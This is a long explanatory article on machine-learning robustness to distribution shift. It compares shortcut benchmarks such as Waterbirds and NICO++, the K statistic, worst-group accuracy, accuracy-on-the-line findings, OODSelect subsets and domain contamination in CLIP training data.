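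*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that ordinary training reached 84.1% accuracy on Waterbirds overall but 69.1% on the worst group. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so a change in the mix of groups can't bring it below the worst-group accuracy. This holds only for groups that are in the test set.

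The best method on Waterbirds was DFR, which trains a model in the ordinary way and then retrains its last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. It raised worst-group accuracy to 91.0%. Yet Bell and colleagues point out that DFR was second worst on NICO++, a benchmark of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, water and autumn. Across all the methods, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Even Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the most popular benchmarks for shortcuts, agreed only mildly. (In CelebA, a model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut.)

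NICO++ poses a different problem, which helps explain the conflict. Some of its combinations of object and setting have no training images, and a method that gives more weight to rare groups can't help a group with no examples. Yang and colleagues don't list NICO++ among their datasets with spurious correlations. They found that existing methods helped when the data had a shortcut or a rare class, but made almost no difference on combinations missing from the training data. Averaging Waterbirds with NICO++ therefore combines performance on shortcuts with performance on missing combinations.

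### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for shortcuts should meet three requirements:

- **Ordinary training fails on some groups.** Otherwise there is nothing for the methods to fix. They measure the standard deviation of an ordinarily trained model's accuracy across groups, which is 12.7 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on ImageNetBG, a test of whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds.
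- **Methods get different scores.** A benchmark on which all methods do equally well can't help anyone choose. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods is 5.3 points on Waterbirds and 2.2 on ImageNetBG.
- **Similar benchmarks agree.** If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the methods alike, and agreement should weaken as the benchmarks become less similar. Bell and colleagues call this convergent validity, a term from the theory of measurement.

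ImageNetBG may fail the first requirement partly because it doesn't record which background each image has, so its "groups" are just the kinds of object. But later work on other benchmarks supports the requirement itself. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ordinary training often performs best on popular OOD datasets because those datasets don't include the changes in shortcuts that would hurt it.

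To test the third requirement, you need a way to measure how similar two benchmarks are. Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much harder the shortcut makes the task, which they measure with a statistic they call *K*.

### How K works

*K* compares two models on the group that suffers most:

1. Train a standard model in the ordinary way. For images, Bell and colleagues use the network ResNet-50.
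2. Train the same model again, but weight each example by the size of the training set divided by the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. This penalises the model for relying on the background.
3. Take the worst group in the test set and find the probability that each model gives to the correct labels.
4. Divide the reweighted model's probability by the ordinary model's, and take the logarithm.

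In symbols,

*K* = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ordinary model) ],

where the labels and images are those of the worst group. Suppose the ordinary model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 on a typical image from this group, and the reweighted model gives it 0.6. With natural logarithms, *K* is log 3, or about 1.1. If reweighting makes no difference, *K* is 0, and if it makes things worse, *K* is negative. (Read literally, the formula multiplies the probabilities of every image in the group, which would usually give far larger numbers. The published values are presumably averages per image.)

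A more common measure is *mutual information*, which captures how much you learn about the label *y* from knowing the attribute *a*, such as the background:

I = Σ P(*y*, *a*) log [ P(*y*, *a*) / (P(*y*) P(*a*)) ].

Mutual information uses only the counts of each combination, so it doesn't show whether a model can exploit the link. If you replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise, the background labels would still match the birds and mutual information would stay the same, but a model could no longer use the shortcut. When Bell and colleagues added noise to Waterbirds images, *K* fell as they added it to the background and rose as they added it to the birds. Noise on the birds makes them harder to recognize, so a model is more likely to rely on the background.

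The two measures rank real benchmarks very differently. The mutual information values below come from Yang and colleagues, and the *K* values from Bell and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Label | Attribute | Mutual information | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| NICO++ | Object | Setting | 0.11 | −0.47 |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 0.06 | 2.39 |
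| CheXpert | Healthy chest X-ray or not | Race and gender | Under 0.001 | 1.35 |

*K* responds to more than shortcuts. On CheXpert, race and gender barely predict the label, yet *K* is as high as on Waterbirds. This is probably because about 90% of the CheXpert data has the same label. Giving small groups more weight can help a model predict the rarer label as well as break a shortcut, and either improvement raises *K*. It is safer to read *K* as a measure of how much rebalancing the groups helps. That may still be useful for choosing a method, since many of the methods work by rebalancing.

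*K* doesn't depend much on the details of training. When Bell and colleagues replaced simple reweighting with a more elaborate method, the new values correlated with the old ones at 0.97. But *K* varies with the type of model, so values from an image network and a language model can't be compared.

### Which benchmarks pass?

For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues plotted its agreement with each of the others, measured as the correlation between the methods' scores, against their difference in *K*. For Waterbirds, the correlation fell by about 0.41 per unit of difference. For ImageNetBG, it fell by only 0.03, so similarity in *K* barely predicted agreement.

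They rejected three of their 11 benchmarks. ImageNetBG met none of the requirements. MultiNLI (MNLI), where negation words are the shortcut, failed only the third. A benchmark of animals and plants from Asia and Europe also failed only the third. They had built it as a check, and it should fail because the region is too hard to recognise from the picture to be a useful shortcut.

They state no cut-off, and one of the benchmarks they kept, MetaShift, is borderline. Its task is to classify pictures as cats or dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the shortcut. It has a slope of 0.15, and its scores vary little between methods, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

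Benchmark scores can also agree because some models are better overall, as happened with checkpoints of one model. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same kind of validity test to 56 AI benchmarks and warns that its analysis of whether different concepts stay distinct doesn't account for this. A training method that fails on every benchmark, as BiDAF did among the question-answering models, could also inflate the correlations between training methods' scores.

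### The three strategies compared

For the main test, Bell and colleagues treated each dataset as if it were new, used each strategy to choose a method, and recorded the method's worst-group accuracy. Choosing by the average over all benchmarks led to GroupDRO, which gives more weight during training to groups with larger errors. Choosing by the average over valid benchmarks led to ReSample, which shows the model examples from small groups more often. Using the closest benchmark led to different methods for different datasets.

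Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Dollar Street contains images of household objects from around the world, grouped by region. CMNIST is Colored MNIST. The last row gives the means, calculated from the published scores.

| New dataset | All: GroupDRO | Valid: ReSample | Closest benchmark | Its best method | Accuracy of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | CheXpert | CBLoss | 87.41 |
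| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | Citybirds | ReWeight | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.52 |
| CMNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | CMNIST | LISA | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | MetaShift | ReSample | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | Citybirds | ReWeight | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++ | Focal | 59.25 |
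| Mean | 71.50 | 72.33 | | | 71.85 |

(ReWeight and CBLoss give more weight to examples from small groups, LISA blends pairs of training examples, and Focal gives less weight to examples the model already finds easy. Bell and colleagues also tested the two averages on CivilComments, where they differed by 0.03 points. It had no closest benchmark, because the only other language dataset was MultiNLI.)

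The closest benchmark gave a better result than the average over all benchmarks on six of the eight datasets, with a mean gain of 0.35 points. Compared with the average over valid benchmarks, it did better on five datasets, tied on one and did worse on two, but its mean was 0.49 points lower. The whole deficit comes from MetaShift, where it was 7.7 points worse. On the other seven datasets, it was better by an average of 0.54 points.

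Filtering the benchmarks before averaging gave the best mean result, while choosing by the closest benchmark won more often but carried more risk. The risk shows in how far each choice fell short of the best available method, which Bell and colleagues report for every dataset in the table except Dollar Street. The method chosen by the full average fell short by 2.3 points on average and 4.5 at most, the one chosen by the valid average by 1.3 on average and 2.4 at most, and the one chosen by the closest benchmark by 2.0 on average and 7.7 at most.

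The valid average is a mild form of the select-few strategy, since it keeps eight of the 11 benchmarks. The three rejected benchmarks probably tipped the full average towards GroupDRO, which was the best method on two of them.

### What went wrong on MetaShift?

The nearest valid benchmark to MetaShift was CMNIST, which was still far from it, with a *K* of 0.80 against MetaShift's 0.18. A team with photographs of cats and dogs would therefore have chosen its method using a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits. NICO++ was almost as near, at a distance of 0.65 compared with 0.62 for CMNIST, so a small error in *K* could have changed the recommendation. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, because the strategy worked well for CelebA, which was even further from its match, CheXpert. CelebA and CheXpert are both dominated by one label, which may be why the same kind of method suits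 them.

The strategy also depends on a single winner, which can easily change. Citybirds and Waterbirds are very similar and have the same *K*, yet LISA, the best method on Waterbirds, scored 2.0 points below the best method on Citybirds and also below GroupDRO. Even on Waterbirds itself, DFR led in Yang and colleagues' results, but LISA led when Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues used test-set scores to choose each method's settings in that comparison, while Bell and colleagues used separate validation data.

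### How much can eight datasets show?

Bell and colleagues give no error bars for the comparison, and on five of the eight datasets, the closest benchmark and the valid average led to results within half a point of each other. Yang and colleagues trained each method three times on Waterbirds and reported a spread of 0.3 to 1.2 points for the six methods in the table above, which gives an idea of the noise. Winning five of seven untied comparisons isn't strong evidence either, since a fair coin would land heads at least five times in seven tosses about 23% of the time.

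The large loss on MetaShift is also uncertain. Its three scores match 156, 148 and 141 correct answers out of 195, the total for three training runs each tested on a worst group of 65 images. If the scores arose this way, the 7.7-point loss amounts to five images per run, and an accuracy of 80% on 65 images has a standard error of about five points. The NICO++ scores seem even less reliable. Three runs that each score one third average 33.33, and raising one of them to two fifths gives 35.56, so a single run may account for the entire gap.

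Two features of the design could also have affected the result:

- Bell and colleagues name one winner for each average, whatever the new dataset is, and don't mention leaving that dataset out of the average. If they included it, its own scores helped to choose its method, which favours the averages. This matters most for MetaShift, where ReSample was the best method of all. On the published scores, ReSample would stay ahead of GroupDRO if you removed any one valid benchmark, but some other method might overtake both.
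- They judged a benchmark valid partly because it agreed with others that had a similar *K*. They then tested the closest-*K* strategy on the same benchmarks, which favours that strategy. Dollar Street is the only dataset in the table from outside this group, and there the closest benchmark won by 0.4 points over the valid average and 0.6 over the full one.

### Has anyone tested the idea again?

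Nobody appears to have published a replication or direct critique of this test. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024), which also uses results on earlier datasets to choose a method for a new one. Jiang and Teney describe each dataset by features such as its size, how closely the label follows the attribute, and how unbalanced the label and the attribute each are, instead of using *K*. They made 720 small datasets by resampling CelebA, rather than using a few benchmarks, and treated 80% of them as past experience and the rest as new problems.

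The table shows the average worst-group error on the new problems, where lower is better. Each column is for a different pretrained image network.

| How the method is chosen | ResNet18 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall on past datasets | 51.3 | 43.4 |
| Most similar past datasets | 49.3 | 41.5 |
| Trained selector | 47.7 | 39.1 |
| Best fixed method, known only in hindsight | 49.8 | 41.4 |
| Best method for each dataset, known only in hindsight | 44.9 | 36.3 |

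Copying what worked on the most similar datasets cut the error by about two points compared with the best overall method. This supports the idea of using the closest benchmark, in a test with far more datasets to match against. But it did no better than a lucky choice of one fixed method for every dataset. The selector, a small neural network trained to predict which methods suit which datasets, did better than both. One explanation is that some features of a dataset matter much more than others for choosing a method, and a simple similarity measure doesn't identify which ones.

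### You need to know the groups

To compute *K* for a new dataset, a team needs group labels for the training data and for a test set that includes the worst group. With those labels, it could also try the methods directly, but *K* takes only two training runs. A full comparison like the one by Bell and colleagues, with 22 methods, 16 settings for each and three repeats of the best, takes about 400.

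The group labels often don't exist. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods for correcting shortcuts when data is scarce and found that labelling groups by hand is often infeasible. An automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very uneven. They also found that validation sets contained too few examples from small groups to choose between models reliably. A team with so few examples has the most to gain from other people's benchmarks, but it would have to estimate *K* from those same examples.

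Guessed group labels may sometimes be good enough. Jiang and Teney inferred the groups by clustering images that the network represents similarly. On the CelebA problems, their selector chose a suitable method 73% of the time with ResNet18 and 72% with CLIP, compared with 75% and 79% when it had the true labels. It is unclear whether *K* would work as well with guessed labels, because Bell and colleagues found that it got worse at detecting a shortcut as they flipped more of the group labels at random.

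## What can an average hide?

Without group labels, researchers usually report one accuracy figure for a whole OOD dataset. That figure is also an average, and it can hide failures on part of the data.

Suppose an OOD test set has 1,000 images: 800 that are much like the training data (part A) and 200 where a shortcut from the training data gives the wrong answer (part B). Suppose also that the models with the highest ID accuracy rely on that shortcut most.

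| Model | ID accuracy | Part A | Part B | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 60 | 50 | 58.0 |
| Medium | 80 | 72 | 40 | 65.6 |
| Strong | 90 | 84 | 30 | 73.2 |

For each extra point of ID accuracy, accuracy rises by 1.2 points on part A, which has 80% of the images, and falls by 1 point on part B, which has the other 20%. The slope for the whole set is the weighted average, 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.76, so the whole set shows accuracy on the line. The overall slope would stay positive until part B made up about 55% of the images.

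### Searching for the hidden part

Salaudeen and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to find parts like B when nobody has labelled them. It works as follows:

1. Train many models on the same ID data. For every model and every OOD example, record whether the model was right.
2. Choose a subset size, *S*. Give each OOD example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjust the weights little by little to minimise

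   corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(*S* − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to *S*, and λ sets how strictly. This search uses 60% of the models, another 20% are used to choose between search results, and the last 20% are used to measure the final correlation.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, from early image networks to recent ones. For Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the models were trained on three locations and tested on a fourth. ID and OOD accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 over all 6,122 photographs from the fourth location, but −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000. The excluded photographs, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, tended to resemble the training data, while the selected ones included partly hidden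 animals and infrared shots.

For each test set, the table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower, the researchers' cut-off for an inverse trend. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation.

| Test set | Examples | Size of subset | Pearson, full set | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
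| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

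(For the chest X-rays, a plot in the study gives 0.86 and −0.60 instead of 0.85 and −0.46.)

The researchers say that using ranks doesn't change their conclusions. That is clearly true for the chest X-rays, where a subset of 30,000 images reverses the order of the models almost perfectly, with Pearson and rank correlations of −0.99. But for hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so the negative Pearson correlation probably comes from a minority of models that score far from the rest. On the 1,000 Terra Incognita photographs, the rank correlation is only −0.22. In their conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues say that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of pooling different examples. That wording fits these results better than another version of the abstract, which says it "often" is.

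### How much of the reversal is real?

Random subsets of the same size kept the positive trend, so small samples alone don't explain the reversal. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong usually had correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect doesn't just collect hard examples. But the correlation for the hardest examples fell to −0.44 on the chest X-rays and −0.51 on the slides from hospital 5.

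The researchers also used CLIP, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, to select the OOD images that looked least like the training data. Ten PACS sketches chosen this way had a correlation of 0.52, and the method did not find the inverse trends on any dataset. Shortcuts can still work on an image that looks unfamiliar, so choosing OOD data by dissimilarity alone is unreliable.

Testing on separate models shows that the reversal isn't specific to the models used in the search. But both steps use the same examples, so the test doesn't show that the reversal would hold on new X-rays from the same hospital.

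The models in the two steps are also related, since a random split can put one version of a network in the search and a larger version in the test. When Salaudeen and colleagues kept each family of networks within a single step, the effect weakened but the trend on the chest X-rays stayed negative. They argue that some weakening is to be expected, because different architectures may learn different shortcuts. However, the chest X-rays are their strongest case, and a weaker reversal might disappear under the same check.

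The reversal disappeared for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify new images without further training. Even the lowest correlations between their ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected subsets were strongly positive, ranging from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of robustness. The models were never trained specifically on the ID data, so the ID data and the subsets may both be OOD for them, or they may have seen both in training. Either way, a subset that exposes the shortcuts in one training set may be of little use for comparing models trained on other data.

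### What is in the subset?

The trend on a subset is also an average, so the chest X-ray result doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients. Suppose a strong model and a weak model classify 100 images. Only the strong model is right on 20, only the weak model is right on 5, and they do equally well on the other 75, so the strong model leads by 15 points. If we remove the 20 images that only the strong model got right and three on which the models do equally well, the weak model leads by 6.5 points on the remaining 77, although it does better on only five of them.

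In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This could be true if she means average accuracy on that subset, but the share of patients who would be better off with a different model could be much smaller.

Some of the reversal could also come from wrong labels. If an X-ray is mislabelled, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. The comparison with the hardest examples is meant to rule out problems like this, but mislabelled images should be among the hardest, and the hardest chest X-rays also showed an inverse trend.

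A change in the balance of labels is a less likely explanation for the X-rays, since 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set have no abnormal finding. There is also some evidence of a medical pattern. The category "Pleural Other", which covers certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, applies to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, though this seven-point gap is too small to define the subset. Models that were better overall also did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest area.

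For the photographs, the researchers asked language and vision models to describe what distinguished the subset. The answers for Terra Incognita included frost and motion blur, which are plausible. One answer for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although it contains pictures of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers call the descriptions inconsistent.

### Should anyone care if the average is good?

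Nobody will use a model only on examples that an algorithm picked because otherwise good models do badly on them. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that such a subset needn't exist, so finding a large one that shows the same pattern for held-out models is evidence of real structure in the data. That is a good reason to investigate the subset, but accuracy on it still doesn't estimate accuracy in use. In the example at the start of this section, the weak model is the better choice only if more than 55% of the user's data resembles part B.

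They argue that a pattern can help on most OOD data and still be harmful, because some harmful patterns are common everywhere. For example, the link between gender and occupation may hold in both the training and test data. A model that relies on it will score well on average but do worse for people who don't fit the pattern. This is their answer to another objection, which they trace to Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation isn't really spurious if it holds in the aggregate.

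Which side is right depends on the goal. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) distinguishes two aims for a model that will face new domains. To perform best on average, the model should use every informative feature, including shortcuts. To perform best in the worst case, it should use only features whose relationship with the label is stable. A company that loses the same amount from every error may reasonably want the best average performance. A hospital that can't accept a high error rate for any group of patients has reason to want the best worst-case performance, and it can't tell from the average whether its model achieves this.

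### When does a test set penalise a shortcut?

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients in the images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet, but it will still do well on the OOD hospital's images if they also show treated patients.

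*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* calls an OOD dataset *misspecified* for testing shortcuts if it lacks the changes that would make relying on shortcuts harmful. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words: out of distribution, the shortcut's link with the label must reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise.

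A simple example with two features shows how much weaker. Each image has a *core* value, which reflects the task, and a *shortcut* value. In the ID data, both average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Two models classify images as follows:

- Model A uses only the core value and predicts the class from its sign. Its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%, where Φ is the normal distribution function.
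- Model B adds the two values and uses the sign of the total. The total averages ±2 with a standard deviation of √2, so its accuracy is Φ(2/√2), or 92.1%. This is the best possible rule for the ID data, so ordinary training will tend towards it.

Now suppose the shortcut averages ±*m* instead of ±1 in the OOD data, and nothing else changes. Model A's accuracy stays at 84.1%, while model B's becomes Φ((1 + *m*)/√2).

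| Shortcut strength OOD (*m*) | Model A | Model B | Is the shortcut harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 84.1% | 92.1% | No |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 88.5% | No |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% | Break-even |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 80.2% | Yes |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% | Yes |

Model B does worse than model A when (1 + *m*)/√2 is below 1, which means *m* is less than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The shortcut can therefore be harmful even if it still points to the right class on average, because it may do so too weakly to justify the weight that model B gives it. More noise can also make the shortcut harmful. With *m* still at 1, this happens when the shortcut's standard deviation rises above √3, or about 1.73.

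At *m* = 0.7, model B's accuracy is 3.6 points lower on the OOD data than on the ID data, while model A's is the same on both. But B is more accurate than A on both datasets, so a researcher who ranks models by OOD accuracy will prefer B, even though it relies on the shortcut.

### Which benchmarks pass?

Colored MNIST is a clear example of how an average can hide reliance on a shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes its three domains as +90%, +80% and −90%, where the sign shows the direction of the correlation between colour and label. Models that rely on colour fail only in the −90% domain. The standard methods in that study had high accuracy in the two positive domains and poor accuracy in the negative one, so an average over all three mostly reflects domains where relying on colour works.

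*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds that most of the leading datasets it examines still show accuracy on the line, a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. This suggests that the datasets are misspecified for measuring robustness. All seven full test sets in the OODSelect study also show this pattern, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99. One way to build better datasets is to look for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change a shortcut.

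According to Stanford HAI, the researchers advise favouring benchmarks without accuracy on the line and being careful about averaging across datasets. But a dataset without accuracy on the line isn't necessarily good. The pattern will also be absent if every model scores near chance or the labels are full of errors.

The question-answering study of ten models shows that this advice can fail badly. The table compares each OOD ranking with the SQuAD ranking, calculated from the study's scores, and with the shortcut criterion.

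| OOD dataset | Tau with SQuAD accuracy | Tau with the shortcut criterion |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| SearchQA | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.09 |

A researcher who kept only the datasets that disagreed with ID accuracy would have chosen the two worst proxies. In this group, models with higher SQuAD scores also tended to rely less on shortcuts, so a good proxy should agree with SQuAD to some extent. Choosing datasets that disagree with ID accuracy makes more sense when models use shortcuts to reach high ID accuracy, as model B does.

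### The choice of models can hide a failure too

Whether you see an inverse trend also depends on which models you compare. The large image study by Wenzel and colleagues found none. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argues that studies like Wenzel's missed such trends because the models they compared were too similar.

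Their main test used Camelyon17, the source of the tissue slides above. They started with ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. They retrained each network's last layer with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 more with a method that pushes models to rely on different features from one another.

Within nearly all of the ten networks, models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The effect was small among the ordinary models, whose ID accuracy varied little, but obvious with the more diverse models included. For some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

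The two-feature example can also produce this curve. Suppose a model adds the core value to *w* times the shortcut value. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, ID accuracy keeps improving, but OOD accuracy is highest when *w* equals *m*. When *m* is 0.7, OOD accuracy rises from 84.1% at *w* = 0 to 88.9% at *w* = 0.7, then falls to 88.5% at *w* = 1.

Teney and colleagues then plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes of training, combining all ten networks. The inverse trend vanished, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had seen the same pattern on some of their datasets. Researchers commonly keep only the version of each model with the best ID accuracy, so they also miss any version with lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

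This helps explain why the same slides show an inverse trend here but correlations of 0.80 and 0.99 in the OODSelect study. Comparing weak and strong architectures mostly shows differences in general ability, while comparing versions of one network is more likely to show differences in what they rely on.

Teney and colleagues report inverse trends on four of five further datasets, but some were slight. On yearbook portraits from different decades, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. On CivilComments, the trade-off was clear when they retrained the whole network but minimal when they retrained only the last layer. On the fifth dataset, which covers hospital readmissions, the trend was mostly positive. They say it is hard to estimate how common inverse trends are, so their results are stronger evidence that these trends exist than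 that most benchmarks have them.

### Averaging over two kinds of shift

An average over datasets can also hide the fact that methods have different strengths. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two kinds of shift in features that don't determine the label, such as the background of a photograph:

- **Diversity shift** comes from features that occur in only the training data or only the test data, such as a drawing style that the model has never seen.
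- **Correlation shift** comes from features that occur in both but have a different relationship with the label, such as a background that goes with cows in training and camels in the test.

If *p* describes the training data, *q* the test data, *z* a feature and *y* a label, the definitions are

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*, over features found in only one of the two, and

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(*p*(*z*)*q*(*z*)) Σ |*p*(*y*|*z*) − *q*(*y*|*z*)| d*z*, over features found in both, where the sum runs over the labels.

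Both shifts range from 0 to 1. Suppose half of all digits are red and half are green, in both the training and test data. In training, 90% of red digits belong to class 1 and 90% of green digits to class 2. In the test data, both figures are 10%. For each colour, the label probabilities differ by 0.8 for each of the two classes, which adds up to 1.6. The square root of the product of the colour's training and test frequencies is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so each colour contributes 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, and the diversity shift is 0 because no colour is new.

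Nobody can list all the features of real images, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training examples from test examples, given the image and its label, and estimated diversity shift and correlation shift from the features it learned. Most of the datasets they examined were dominated by one kind of shift. They then compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for OOD data, on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method got +1 for each dataset where it scored above the error bar for ordinary training and −1 for each where it scored below the error bar.

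| Method | Diversity shift (4 datasets) | Correlation shift (3 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

No method beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift, which could explain some of the disagreement that Bell and colleagues found between benchmarks. But the evidence that methods specialise is weak, because VREx and GroupDRO got their +1 from Colored MNIST alone. GroupDRO's accuracy there was 32.5%, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training, both below the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes.

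IRM, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every training domain, has the highest raw average over all seven datasets, at 71.4% compared with 67.3% for ordinary training (calculated from the published scores). Its whole lead comes from Colored MNIST, where it scored 60.2%. Over the other six datasets, IRM averages 73.3% and ordinary training 73.6%.

Ye and colleagues recommend testing methods on both kinds of dataset. Reporting results for each kind separately would reveal a trade-off that the overall average hides. But giving each dataset a single label is also a simplification. Ye and colleagues class Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 as dominated by diversity shift, and OODSelect found inverse trends within both datasets.

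## Can a good dataset be recognised before the results are in?

A team makes an informed choice of dataset only if it can state its reason before seeing any results and the reason still holds for models that were not used to find it. Few of the cues researchers have tried come close to meeting both conditions.

| Cue | Verdict so far | Tested on fresh models? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar shortcut difficulty (*K*) | Beat averaging on most datasets, with one large loss | No, only on fresh datasets |
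| Distance in an embedding space | Tracks how far scores fall, not how well a dataset ranks models | Only for images, where it failed |
| Quality as training data | No clear relation over six datasets | No |
| Text format | A guess made after two datasets had done badly | No |
| Size of the performance drop | Long passages or an extra label can cause a drop too | No |
| Variety of image corruptions | Predicts robustness to natural shifts slightly better | Partly |

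*TabMF* (2026) turns each table into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Across nine prediction tasks, the distance between the embeddings of the ID and OOD tables had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the average drop in accuracy. That distance could help estimate how much accuracy a model will lose, but it wouldn't help rank models.

### Is the dataset still out-of-distribution?

None of these cues matters if the models have already trained on data like the test set. ImageNet-Sketch (hand-drawn sketches) and ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other artistic versions of objects) were clearly OOD for classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. CLIP models did far better on both than those classifiers, but they train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, including many drawings.

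An earlier study had removed the training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were still drawings, paintings and the like, which they call renditions. Removing copies of a test sketch leaves all the other sketches in place. They call this *domain contamination*, and they tested how much of CLIP's success it explains:

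1. They started with LAION-200M, about 200 million captioned web images left after removing near-duplicates from a larger collection.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand, plus 1,000 from each of 12 test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions have flat or simplified textures.
3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled web images and made them strict enough that 98% of the validation images they accepted were correct. This strictness was expensive, because the classifier for natural images then missed more than half of them.
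4. They used the classifiers to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and to remove stray images from the test sets.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on several collections of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
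| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high. The natural-only model did slightly better than the others on natural images, so it wasn't simply worse overall. The pattern also held for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition test sets, the natural-only model was about 40% as accurate as one trained on random web images.

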